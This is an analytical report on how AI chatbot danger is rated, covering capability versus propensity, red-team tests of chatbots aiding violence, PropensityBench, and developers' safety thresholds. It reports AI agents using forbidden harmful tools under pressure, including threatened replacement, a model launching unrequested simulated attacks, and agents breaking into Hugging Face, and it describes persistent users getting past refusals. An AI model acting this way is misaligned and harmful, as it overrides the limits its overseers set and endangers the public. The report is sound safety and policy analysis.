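The amount of direction can reverse a ranking. Suppose that chatbot A can complete 80% of the harmful tasks it attempts but complies with only 2% of harmful requests. Chatbot B can complete only 20% but complies with 50%. (All of these figures are invented.)

If a user makes one request, the chance of getting a completed harmful task is 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% with A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% with B. If a thousand people each make one request, A completes about 16 harmful tasks and B about 100, so B is much worse by this measure.

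Now suppose that one user tries fifty times to get help with the same task, and each try has the same independent chance of getting past the refusals. The chance that A complies at least once is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A can do 80% of tasks, so the user's overall chance of success is 0.64 × 0.8, or about 51%. B is almost certain to comply at least once, but it can do only 20% of tasks, so the user's chance with B is about 20%. A is the worse of the two from the fifteenth try onward.

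| How somebody directs the chatbot | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 1.6% | 10% |
| Fifty tries at one task | 51% | 20% |
| No refusals at all | 80% | 20% |

The second row assumes that ability is fixed for each task, so that if B can't do a task on one try, it can't do it on any other. If B instead had a fresh 20% chance of completing the task each time it complied, at least one of fifty tries would succeed more than 99% of the time with B and about 55% of the time with A, so B would still be worse. Real failures are probably a mixture of the two kinds. A rater who wants to extrapolate from one try to fifty should therefore run the same task several times to see whether the model fails consistently.

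The tries may not be independent either. If A refuses a request however the user words it, forty-nine more tries won't help. The example also counts all tasks equally, although the tasks only A can do may well be the harder and more harmful ones.

### What happens when people ask

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN tested how ten popular chatbots respond to a user who seems to be planning violence. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in Malay Mail. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* describes 18 scenarios, nine in each country, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Each test had four questions, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Investigație CNN*.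 The "boy" first seemed distressed, then asked about past attacks, and finally about targets and weapons.

At these last stages, eight of the ten chatbots helped more than half the time. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic's Claude performed best, refusing 68% of the time and actively discouraging the user 76% of the time, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports an average discouragement rate of 12% across all ten chatbots. If that average weights each chatbot equally, the other nine discouraged the user about 5% of the time on average.

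Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, encouraged violence in seven cases, whereas most of the others helped with planning but did not urge the user on. A count of refusals would not distinguish between these faults. They probably endanger different people, because encouragement matters most for someone who is still undecided, while practical help matters most for someone who has already decided to act.

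The test measured compliance with plain requests that came with obvious warning signs. It didn't measure how often real teenagers make such requests, or how much the answers would have helped them. On the second point, Google told AFP that its current model gives no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web contains. Google also said the test had used an older model, and Meta said it had fixed the problem, so the percentages may no longer describe either product. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* cautions that the findings seem limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are enough to distinguish Claude from Perplexity, but too few to rank chatbots with similar scores.

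A test by the US Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, involved more effort. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that its investigators posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. This took them less than half a day in May 2026, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). Claude helped too, although it had refused most often in the CCDH test. The tasks were different and the versions probably were as well, so the two tests didn't measure the same thing. But the results fit the pattern of chatbot A, whose low rate of compliance protects much better against a casual request than against an afternoon of effort.

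Neither test shows that an attack would have succeeded. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of red-teaming in general, the practice of deliberately trying to get harmful output from a model. Testers usually stop once harmful content appears, and they rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. Such tests are good evidence that safeguards failed but weaker evidence about capability, because a bad plan counts as a safeguard failure just as much as a good one.

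### When nobody asks for harm

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models choose harmful means on their own when a user has given them a legitimate job. The study ran 12 language models as agents, which could act by operating software tools. In every task the model had a safe tool and a harmful one, both of which would supposedly get the job done. The instructions named the harmful tool, forbade its use and described the damage it would do.

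The safe tool always returned an error, and the model was told (truthfully, within the simulation) that this was not its fault. The model then received up to 12 messages that increased the pressure, for example by mentioning deadlines, lost revenue or its own replacement. It could keep trying the safe tool, give up, or use the forbidden one. Both tools were simulated and easy to use, so a model couldn't score well just by being incompetent. The 5,874 tasks covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation (an AI system copying or spreading itself).

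The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each of several models used the forbidden tool at any point. The last column shows the results when Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
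| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash has the third-lowest score of the twelve models without pressure and the second-highest with it. A rater who tested it only without pressure would have called it one of the safest. A model's propensity therefore depends on the circumstances, and a propensity rating means little unless the rater describes them.

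The simulation was rather artificial because the forbidden tool was the only way to finish, whereas in a real office somebody would eventually repair the safe one. The scores under pressure also accumulate over as many as 156 turns, so 46.9% is not the chance of misconduct in any one decision. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. The comparison between the columns is more informative than the absolute figures.

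Newer models can also do serious harm without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested simulated attacks in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were off, so the figures measure propensity in that test rather than the public product's default behaviour. They also depend on capability, because a model that tended to attack but didn't know how would have scored lower. Still, a rater who assumes that serious harm requires a malicious user would miss the harm a system can do by default when it acts on its own.

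### What a chatbot says it would do

Many tests of propensity are questionnaires about what a model would do, which take much less work than building a simulation and watching what the model does. In one that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe, the model is told that it is babysitting and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. They also count MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from text adventure games, as a questionnaire. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index includes a test of that kind.

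Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to a questionnaire are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model would do. Their main example is an AI system about to be retired. In a questionnaire, the model would read that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then answer whether it would. An agent at work would instead receive a stream of chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a list of files, and a cheerful email that mentions an update. It would have to work out that it was about to be replaced and that it could do something about it. It could also act in many ways that no questionnaire lists, and each action would change what it saw next.

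They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open. PropensityBench gives them some support. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time on average, yet they used the tools in nearly half the tasks under full pressure. This shows that testing whether a model knows the rules is a poor substitute for observing its behavior. It doesn't show that the models misreported their own tendencies, because knowing a rule is different from predicting that one will follow it.

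### Why more is not always better

Capability and propensity also need different mathematics. The usual way to model ability comes from the theory of exam questions, which treats the chance of success as a curve:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply P, the chance of a correct answer, rises around that difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. As ability increases, P keeps rising towards 1, because being better at chemistry, for example, doesn't make anyone worse at a chemistry question.

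A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use risk aversion as an example. Someone can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless chooser takes the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the $10, so both get it wrong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task an ideal band, with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and multiply two curves:

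P = K × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

θ is now the strength of the tendency. The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit and the second falls as θ passes the upper one, so their product is hill-shaped. *K* scales the product so that its peak is exactly 1. The slope *a* is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps P close to 0.5 at the two limits.

In the gambling example, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the adjustments give *a* = 1.65 and *K* = 1.08. A chooser in the middle of the band, at −1, succeeds with probability 1. The probability falls to about 0.54 at the upper limit of 1, and to about 0.04 for a very timid chooser at 3. If θ were an ability with difficulty −3 and the same slope, the probabilities at those three points would be about 0.96, 0.999 and almost 1.

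The exam formula for ability is a special case of the new one. If the upper limit goes to infinity, a chatbot can't have too much of the tendency, so the second curve is always 1 and the exam formula remains. If the lower limit goes to minus infinity instead, the curve only falls as the tendency increases.

What a chatbot does when directed and what it does by default both matter for harm ratings. Its readiness to refuse requests should probably fall within a range, since a chatbot that refuses too little helps bombers, and one that refuses too much won't help with chemistry homework or tell a frightened patient what an overdose does. A rating that rewards every refusal would give the best grade to a chatbot that refuses everything. For attacks that nobody requested, fewer always seems better, so the rating should fall as they increase.

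Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four other tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. They pushed six families of models in both directions on each tendency, and found that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. Capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. It's plausible that these results also hold for harmful tendencies, but raters shouldn't assume so, because developers train models specifically to hide or suppress those, and don't do this for a preference between colours.

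### Are more capable models more dangerous?

Three findings on this question appear to conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues cite research showing that scores on safety benchmarks tend to improve as models become more capable in general. The researchers warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer passes off an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that capability has little to do with propensity. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile*, conclude that harmful output gets worse and more varied as models improve.

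Ma and colleagues collected more than 80,000 pieces of harmful content from 23 leading models, in 15 categories from fraud to weapons. They scored how harmful each model's output was and how wide a range of harms it covered. Like Sehwag and colleagues, they compared these scores with each model's standing on LMArena, a league table of general ability. More capable models tended to produce a wider range of harms (a correlation of 0.55, with a 1.8% chance of a result that strong if there were no real relationship). Their output also tended to be more harmful, but that correlation was not statistically significant (0.35, with a corresponding chance of 14.9%). In the Qwen 3.5 family, the smallest model scored 0.45 for harmfulness, the second-smallest 0.40 (the lowest), a medium-sized model 0.66 (the highest), and the largest 0.63.

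The three findings are mostly about different things. Many safety benchmarks test truthfulness, for example, and a model that knows more can presumably give more true answers, so its safety score rises with its ability. *PropensityBench* gives every model the same easy tools and records only which one it picks. *HarmProfile* examines what models produce after their safeguards have failed, and a more capable model can be expected to write a more detailed scam. A developer that replaced chatbot B with chatbot A would see fewer harmful answers, but the harmful ones would be worse.

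The statistics are also too weak to show that the two papers contradict each other. Sehwag and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.10 from only 12 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.6. Even its direction is unclear, because the paper's text describes it as a link between ability and safety, while a caption describes it as a link between ability and misconduct. *HarmProfile* reports a correlation of 0.35, apparently from about 18 models, judging by the published figures, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.1 to 0.7. These ranges overlap so much that "decoupled" and "grows with capability" could both describe the same modest relationship.

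The harmfulness score averages two measures that agree only moderately (a correlation of 0.41): an automatic grade and the share of comparisons a model "wins" against other models, as judged by a language model. Ma and colleagues say that they measured what models produce in one kind of safety failure, which isn't necessarily the most harm they could do. *HarmProfile* therefore shows something between propensity and capability, and its scores are not a ranking of either.

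### Rating the worst case or the usual case

Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful ends. The argument for this is that safeguards are temporary. Once someone finds a new way past them or steals the weights, or the developer publishes the weights, what the model used to refuse no longer matters. Attackers also choose when and how to use the model, so an average over ordinary users gives little idea of what an attacker can achieve.

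People who prefer to rate behaviour can reply that a worst-case rating describes almost nobody's experience of a chatbot. A distressed teenager won't retrain a model, and is much more likely to be hurt by one that encourages him than by one that could help an expert design a weapon. A worst-case rating would also give similar grades to all the most capable models, since many of the abilities that help a chemist also help a poisoner. It would give developers no credit for better safeguards, and so less reason to build them. It would also rank B as safer than A even if B hurt six times as many people in ordinary use.

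Whether A or B deserves the worse grade depends mainly on how many successes the harm requires. If one success could kill thousands of people, the grade should reflect the chance that the most determined user succeeds, so A deserves the worse one. Fraud, bad medical advice and encouragement of self-harm add up over many users, most of whom ask once and don't use tricks, so B deserves the worse grade for those harms. The worst case matters more when a chatbot's weights can be downloaded, because one person can share an unrestricted copy with everyone else.

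Even under the worst-case rule, a developer has to assess more than capability. Shevlane and colleagues say that releasing a highly dangerous model requires very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. If a developer knew only that chatbot A could complete 80% of harmful tasks, it would still have to find out how often A complied with harmful requests, how long its refusals lasted against a persistent user, and what it did when nobody had asked for harm.

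## How do AI developers assign danger levels, and do the levels mean the same thing?

AI developers mostly rate the harm a model could do if someone misused it, and they rate each kind of harm separately. OpenAI can give one model a higher level for biological weapons than for cyber-attacks, and it doesn't combine the two into a grade for the whole chatbot. Its "High" therefore means something very different from Common Sense Media's "High Risk", which applies to a chatbot as a whole.

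At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that six more companies had promised a framework but not published one, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek had not promised one.

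The Seoul promise was about risk, but most companies responded by setting thresholds for capability, probably because a model is much easier to test than the world it will be released into.

### From a scenario to a safeguard

OpenAI's work on biological weapons illustrates the usual process. OpenAI starts with a scenario in which someone with little training wants to make a known biological weapon, then divides the task into five stages: forming the idea, getting the materials, producing more of the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it.

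Developers then describe an ability that would make the scenario much more likely. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The next level, Critical, covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can do the engineering or synthesis from start to finish without human help.

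Testers can't ask novices to build a real weapon, so they test parts of the task. Some written questions cover the five stages. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, and experts score only about 22% on it. Specialists also try to extract dangerous help from the model and judge how useful that help would be.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership approves or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the process. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, because someone could steal it, or it could do harm by itself, before any customer has access.

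To rate a model High, somebody at OpenAI has to judge whether its help is "meaningful", and whether a model that answers written questions well could also help a beginner complete real laboratory work. No particular test score determines the rating.

Anthropic leaves even more to the final judgement, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, doesn't specify in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer must make "a compelling argument" that there is no significant increase in the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. Anthropic gives its reasoning for each model in a system card, the report that accompanies a release. Outsiders can then criticise the argument, but they can't tell from the policy what result would have changed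 the level.

OpenAI may soon change its rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Two weeks after that report, OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds, and its *Safety* news page shows no new version among the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

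OpenAI also has a second set of levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. The older *Preparedness Framework* has no High or Critical level for either. The newer document explains how the company's practices fit laws in California and the European Union, while the older one "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). So even for a single company, a reader needs to know which document a level comes from.

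### Reached, or not ruled out

A company can put a model at a level because it believes the model has the capability, or because it can't show that the model lacks it, so the same level can mean different things. Suppose that after all the tests, experts put the chance that a model could meaningfully help a novice at 30%. Two companies with the same definition of High and the same evidence could still rate the model differently. One that requires the threshold to be more likely crossed than not would rate it below High, while one that wants to be 95% sure of safety would rate it High.

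A "not ruled out" result depends on the tests as well as the model. A cautious company with crude tests can rule out very little, so it would give more models the higher level than an equally cautious company with good tests. Better tests could later lower a model's level even though the model hadn't changed.

OpenAI used the cautious rule in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate software, as High in biology. It did the same for GPT-5 the next month, saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

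The published results for GPT-5 show why the decision was hard. Anterola and colleagues put its score on the Virology Capabilities Test at about 41%, nearly twice the experts' score, and report that it had reached the ceiling on written questions about all five stages. But a model can outscore virologists and still be unable to help a beginner keep a cell culture alive. OpenAI had to guess how far the scores would translate into practical success, and it chose the more cautious rating. That seems right to me, since unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than an epidemic, but it means that the "High" rating reflected OpenAI's uncertainty as much as the model's abilities.

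The claim about GPT-6 Astra changed from one kind to the other in 25 days. OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cyber if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

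On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. The announcement cites internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, but gives no scores. On 1 September, after more evidence and further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

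OpenAI took precautions before it was certain. In August it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, paused internal work that didn't meet the new security rules, and set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning and could interrupt risky activity. The two statements therefore differed more in what they told the public than in whether OpenAI took precautions. The second statement also required judgement, because nobody has specified how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

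Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. CB-2 concerns more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

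CB-1 also began as a "not ruled out" level. Anthropic first applied it to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, provisionally and as a precaution, and kept it for later models. The harder decision now is whether to apply CB-2. For earlier models, Anthropic's evidence included trials with experts. Opus 4 multiplied the experts' scores for a laboratory protocol by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so 1.97 can't be reliably distinguished from 2. For Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic relied partly on the finding that no single plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

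The wording of CB-2 doesn't settle the matter either. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that, taken "at face value", the text covers many models that already give "significant help" to people working on new chemical and biological weapons. It rejected this "very literal reading" because it doesn't match the risks the policy is meant to address, and indicated that it would probably revise the text. It also found CB-1 too vaguely worded to judge with confidence. Anthropic may well be right that the literal reading of CB-2 is a poor match for the risks, since saving an expert an hour of reading would arguably count as significant help. But then "below CB-2" means below a threshold that Anthropic has in mind, which outsiders can't identify by reading the policy.

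### One kind of attack, three policies

The differences between companies are clearest in cyber. The table paraphrases the thresholds that Anterola and colleagues collected from three companies' policies.

| Policy | Level | What puts a model there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | It removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
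| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | It exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Cyber uplift level 1 | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | Not applicable |

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describe how much harm it would add compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose a model can break into a typical company network by itself, but criminals can already buy ordinary software that does this just as well. The model meets OpenAI's description of High, but it probably doesn't meet Google DeepMind's, because the criminals gain almost nothing from it.

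Conversely, a model that can't automate an attack from end to end could still add a great deal of harm by saving thousands of human hackers a few hours on each one. Anterola and colleagues nonetheless think that OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly similar harm, and that the two companies could agree on a common level. That's plausible for most real models, but where the two definitions differ, a company would have a reason to prefer one of them.

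In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic described a cyber capability that covered sophisticated and destructive attacks, but said the exact threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic continued to test its models for hacking ability, but had no written commitment to add safeguards in response to any particular result.

Two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, each attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and set up an access programme for trusted users. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber rule that it could trigger.

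Ten runs are too few to show that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would still arise about one time in six, and an earlier report had Mythos Preview at three in ten. But the comparison requires only that Anthropic's model did at least about as well as one that OpenAI rated High, and it did. The missing threshold means only that Anthropic's policy didn't require precautions, and the company may have taken them anyway.

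Even the names of the levels are misleading, because companies use the same name for different thresholds. OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two levels, while Google DeepMind uses it for its only cyber threshold. Jackson and colleagues list several other uses. Amazon's critical threshold covers a model that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them, which seems closer to OpenAI's High. Microsoft has both a High and a Critical level, and a model can reach Critical by giving a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws. A headline about a "critical" cyber model is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the company.

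### Similar words in biology

The companies agree much more closely on the lower level for biological weapons. OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1 and Google DeepMind's "CBRN uplift level 1" (short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) all describe substantial help for people with limited skills or resources. Despite the similar wording, the companies' ratings differed. As a precaution, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4 at CB-1 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same when it rated GPT-5 as High in August. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached uplift level 1.

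Gemini 3 Pro may have been less useful to a would-be poisoner, or Google DeepMind may have wanted positive evidence while the other two developers acted on doubt. Google DeepMind's threshold also requires additional expected harm on a severe scale, which is harder to show than help for a novice. Readers can't tell from the three ratings alone which explanation is right.

The upper levels have different criteria. A model that could make a known but not very contagious pathogen from start to finish, with no human help, would arguably meet OpenAI's Critical level. It would fall short of CB-2 because the pathogen couldn't do far more damage than COVID-19. Google DeepMind has published no equivalent of either level.

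All three companies also have thresholds for models that speed up AI research itself. Anterola and colleagues found these the easiest to reconcile. The common minimum they propose is a model that causes AI to progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. This required reading "several months" as three, and Google DeepMind's phrase "substantially accelerating" as compatible with a factor of five. Those readings seem fair, but the companies haven't agreed to them.

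### Compared with what, and in whose hands?

Jackson and colleagues found several weaknesses in the industry's cyber thresholds. One of the two that matter most for comparing levels is that many companies don't say clearly what they compare a model with, although any measure of uplift depends on that comparison.

Many frameworks compare a new model with existing AI models. Suppose that 20% of attempts at some attack succeed without AI, and that three successive generations of models raise this to 25%, 30% and 35%. A company that acts only when a new model adds ten percentage points to the previous model's rate would not act on any of them, because each adds only five. If it compared each model with the rate without AI instead, it would act at the second generation. Jackson and colleagues fear that comparisons with earlier models gradually make an intolerable risk look normal.

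Some developers do specify a baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed one, the tools available in 2021. Amazon's cyber threshold uses other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline will shift as better tools become public.

The other weakness is that many thresholds don't specify the attacker's skill, so a company that tests a model only with beginners could miss what an expert would do with it. OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold don't describe an attacker at all. Amazon's threshold does, with undergraduate-level knowledge as an example. Magic, a smaller AI developer, is more precise. One part of its threshold describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Skill matters less for a threshold like OpenAI's Critical, where the model carries out an attack from a general goal, because the attacker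 has little left to do.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the twelve published frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessors, from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria covering how it identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises responsibility for them. They gave supporting quotations and a reason for each score.

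Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The assessors calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it followed the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. A typical company could therefore improve a lot by copying what others already do.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, the result most relevant to comparing danger levels. Companies often used "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition an outsider could check. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Few had much independent oversight of those decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer in any detail.

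The percentages measure what companies promised in writing. A company could score well with an excellent document that it ignored, or badly because its document was thin, even if it was careful in practice. The criteria also come from a framework that one of the assessors had helped to write, so a company with a different view of risk management might dispute the criteria as well as its score. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it has since rewritten.

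### Should the thresholds be more precise?

Companies have good reasons for keeping their thresholds imprecise. Before the first AI safety summit in 2023, OpenAI described the understanding of catastrophic risk as "nascent and developing rapidly" and promised to keep updating its assessments. OpenAI (2025) calls its framework "a living document". A precise threshold can go out of date quickly. Models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a well-known set of hacking problems, so a company that had tied its highest level to 80% on that test could no longer use the threshold to distinguish between its strongest models.

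Room for judgement can also make a company more careful. If OpenAI's framework had required proof that a novice could succeed, OpenAI would have had no rule for treating GPT-5 as High. But it also lets a company be less careful, and readers of a policy can't tell in advance how the company will use that judgement.

Companies' products also differ. Safeguards are weaker once a model's weights are public, so it would make sense for a developer that publishes them to act at a lower level of capability. This is a good reason for companies to use different safeguards, but a weaker one for them to measure capability differently. A common minimum would still let any company set a stricter threshold.

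One argument against vague thresholds concerns competition. Anterola and colleagues argue that when nobody can compare thresholds, a company can release a model quickly and still claim to keep the same kind of promise as its rivals, who then feel pressure to do the same. The companies recognise the problem. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection, and Anthropic calls safety a "collective action problem".

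California law may give developers another reason to stay vague. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, but not for having a weaker framework than its competitors. It can more easily check a promise to act at a specific result than a promise to act on "significant" assistance, because the company can dispute what counts as significant.

Some companies have set more precise thresholds. Magic's includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of discovering zero-days. One of Meta's thresholds refers to flaws that would take human experts an average of at least a month to find. In its first framework, OpenAI proposed that a model might be rated High if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

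OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by a critic of the AI companies, finds the new structure more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. It would be useful to fix this omission first. Even without a perfect test, a company can state who it imagines using the model, what it compares the model with, and whether it acts on a 5% or a 50% chance that the model has reached a given danger level.

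OpenAI has since asked for shared thresholds. In an essay of 30 November 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Companies could probably compare perplexity more easily than "meaningful" assistance if they all used the same text, but perplexity is another measure of general ability rather than of the ability to do harm.

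## How far do capability tests show the harm a chatbot could cause?

AI companies base their danger levels largely on capability tests, which can be wrong in either direction. If testers don't bring out a model's full abilities, the result understates what an attacker could do with it. If a model scores very well on an exam about laboratory work but can't help a beginner do that work, the result overstates the danger. Both errors can occur in the same set of tests on one model, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

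### Getting the best out of a model

Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best possible performance on a test. Testers can give the model tools, reword its instructions, allow it several attempts, let it use more computing power on each attempt, or train it further on the task.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how the company tested Code World Model, which writes and analyses computer code, before publishing its weights. Meta compared it with three other downloadable models. Meta allowed the models very long answers, tried various standing instructions and reported the best results. On written biology and chemistry questions, Code World Model did best with no standing instructions. In the hacking challenges, each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes, and one success counted as a pass because real attackers can try more than once.

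Meta did less with tools and training. It gave the models only a command line and the programming language Python, and acknowledges that better tools might have revealed more ability. It also didn't retrain any model to remove its refusals or teach it harmful skills, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for a model anyone can download, since one expert can retrain it and share the result.

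The lack of retraining may have affected the scores. One of the comparison models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, sometimes gave "soft refusals", describing in general terms how to solve a challenge instead of solving it. In one test it solved 11 of the 40 challenges, more than any of the others, but none of those labelled hard. Meta suggests that the soft refusals may be part of the reason, so the result doesn't show how many of the hard challenges the model was unable to solve.

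A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a task without cheating can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) calls this the "capability elicitation problem". It mentions a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance, which few testers would have thought to try.

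Chance adds further uncertainty to test results. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate in that set-up could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. After a hundred failures in a row, the upper limit drops to about 3%. But repeating the task doesn't show what the model would do with different tools or more training.

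Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin. If a model is close enough to a harmful ability that further training or better tools could plausibly give it that ability, testers should treat the misuse as plausible. Testers can also train a copy of the model to do the dangerous task. If the copy still can't do it, the original probably can't either. This is stronger evidence than a failure without such training, but the test involves deliberately trying to make a dangerous model, which somebody could then steal.

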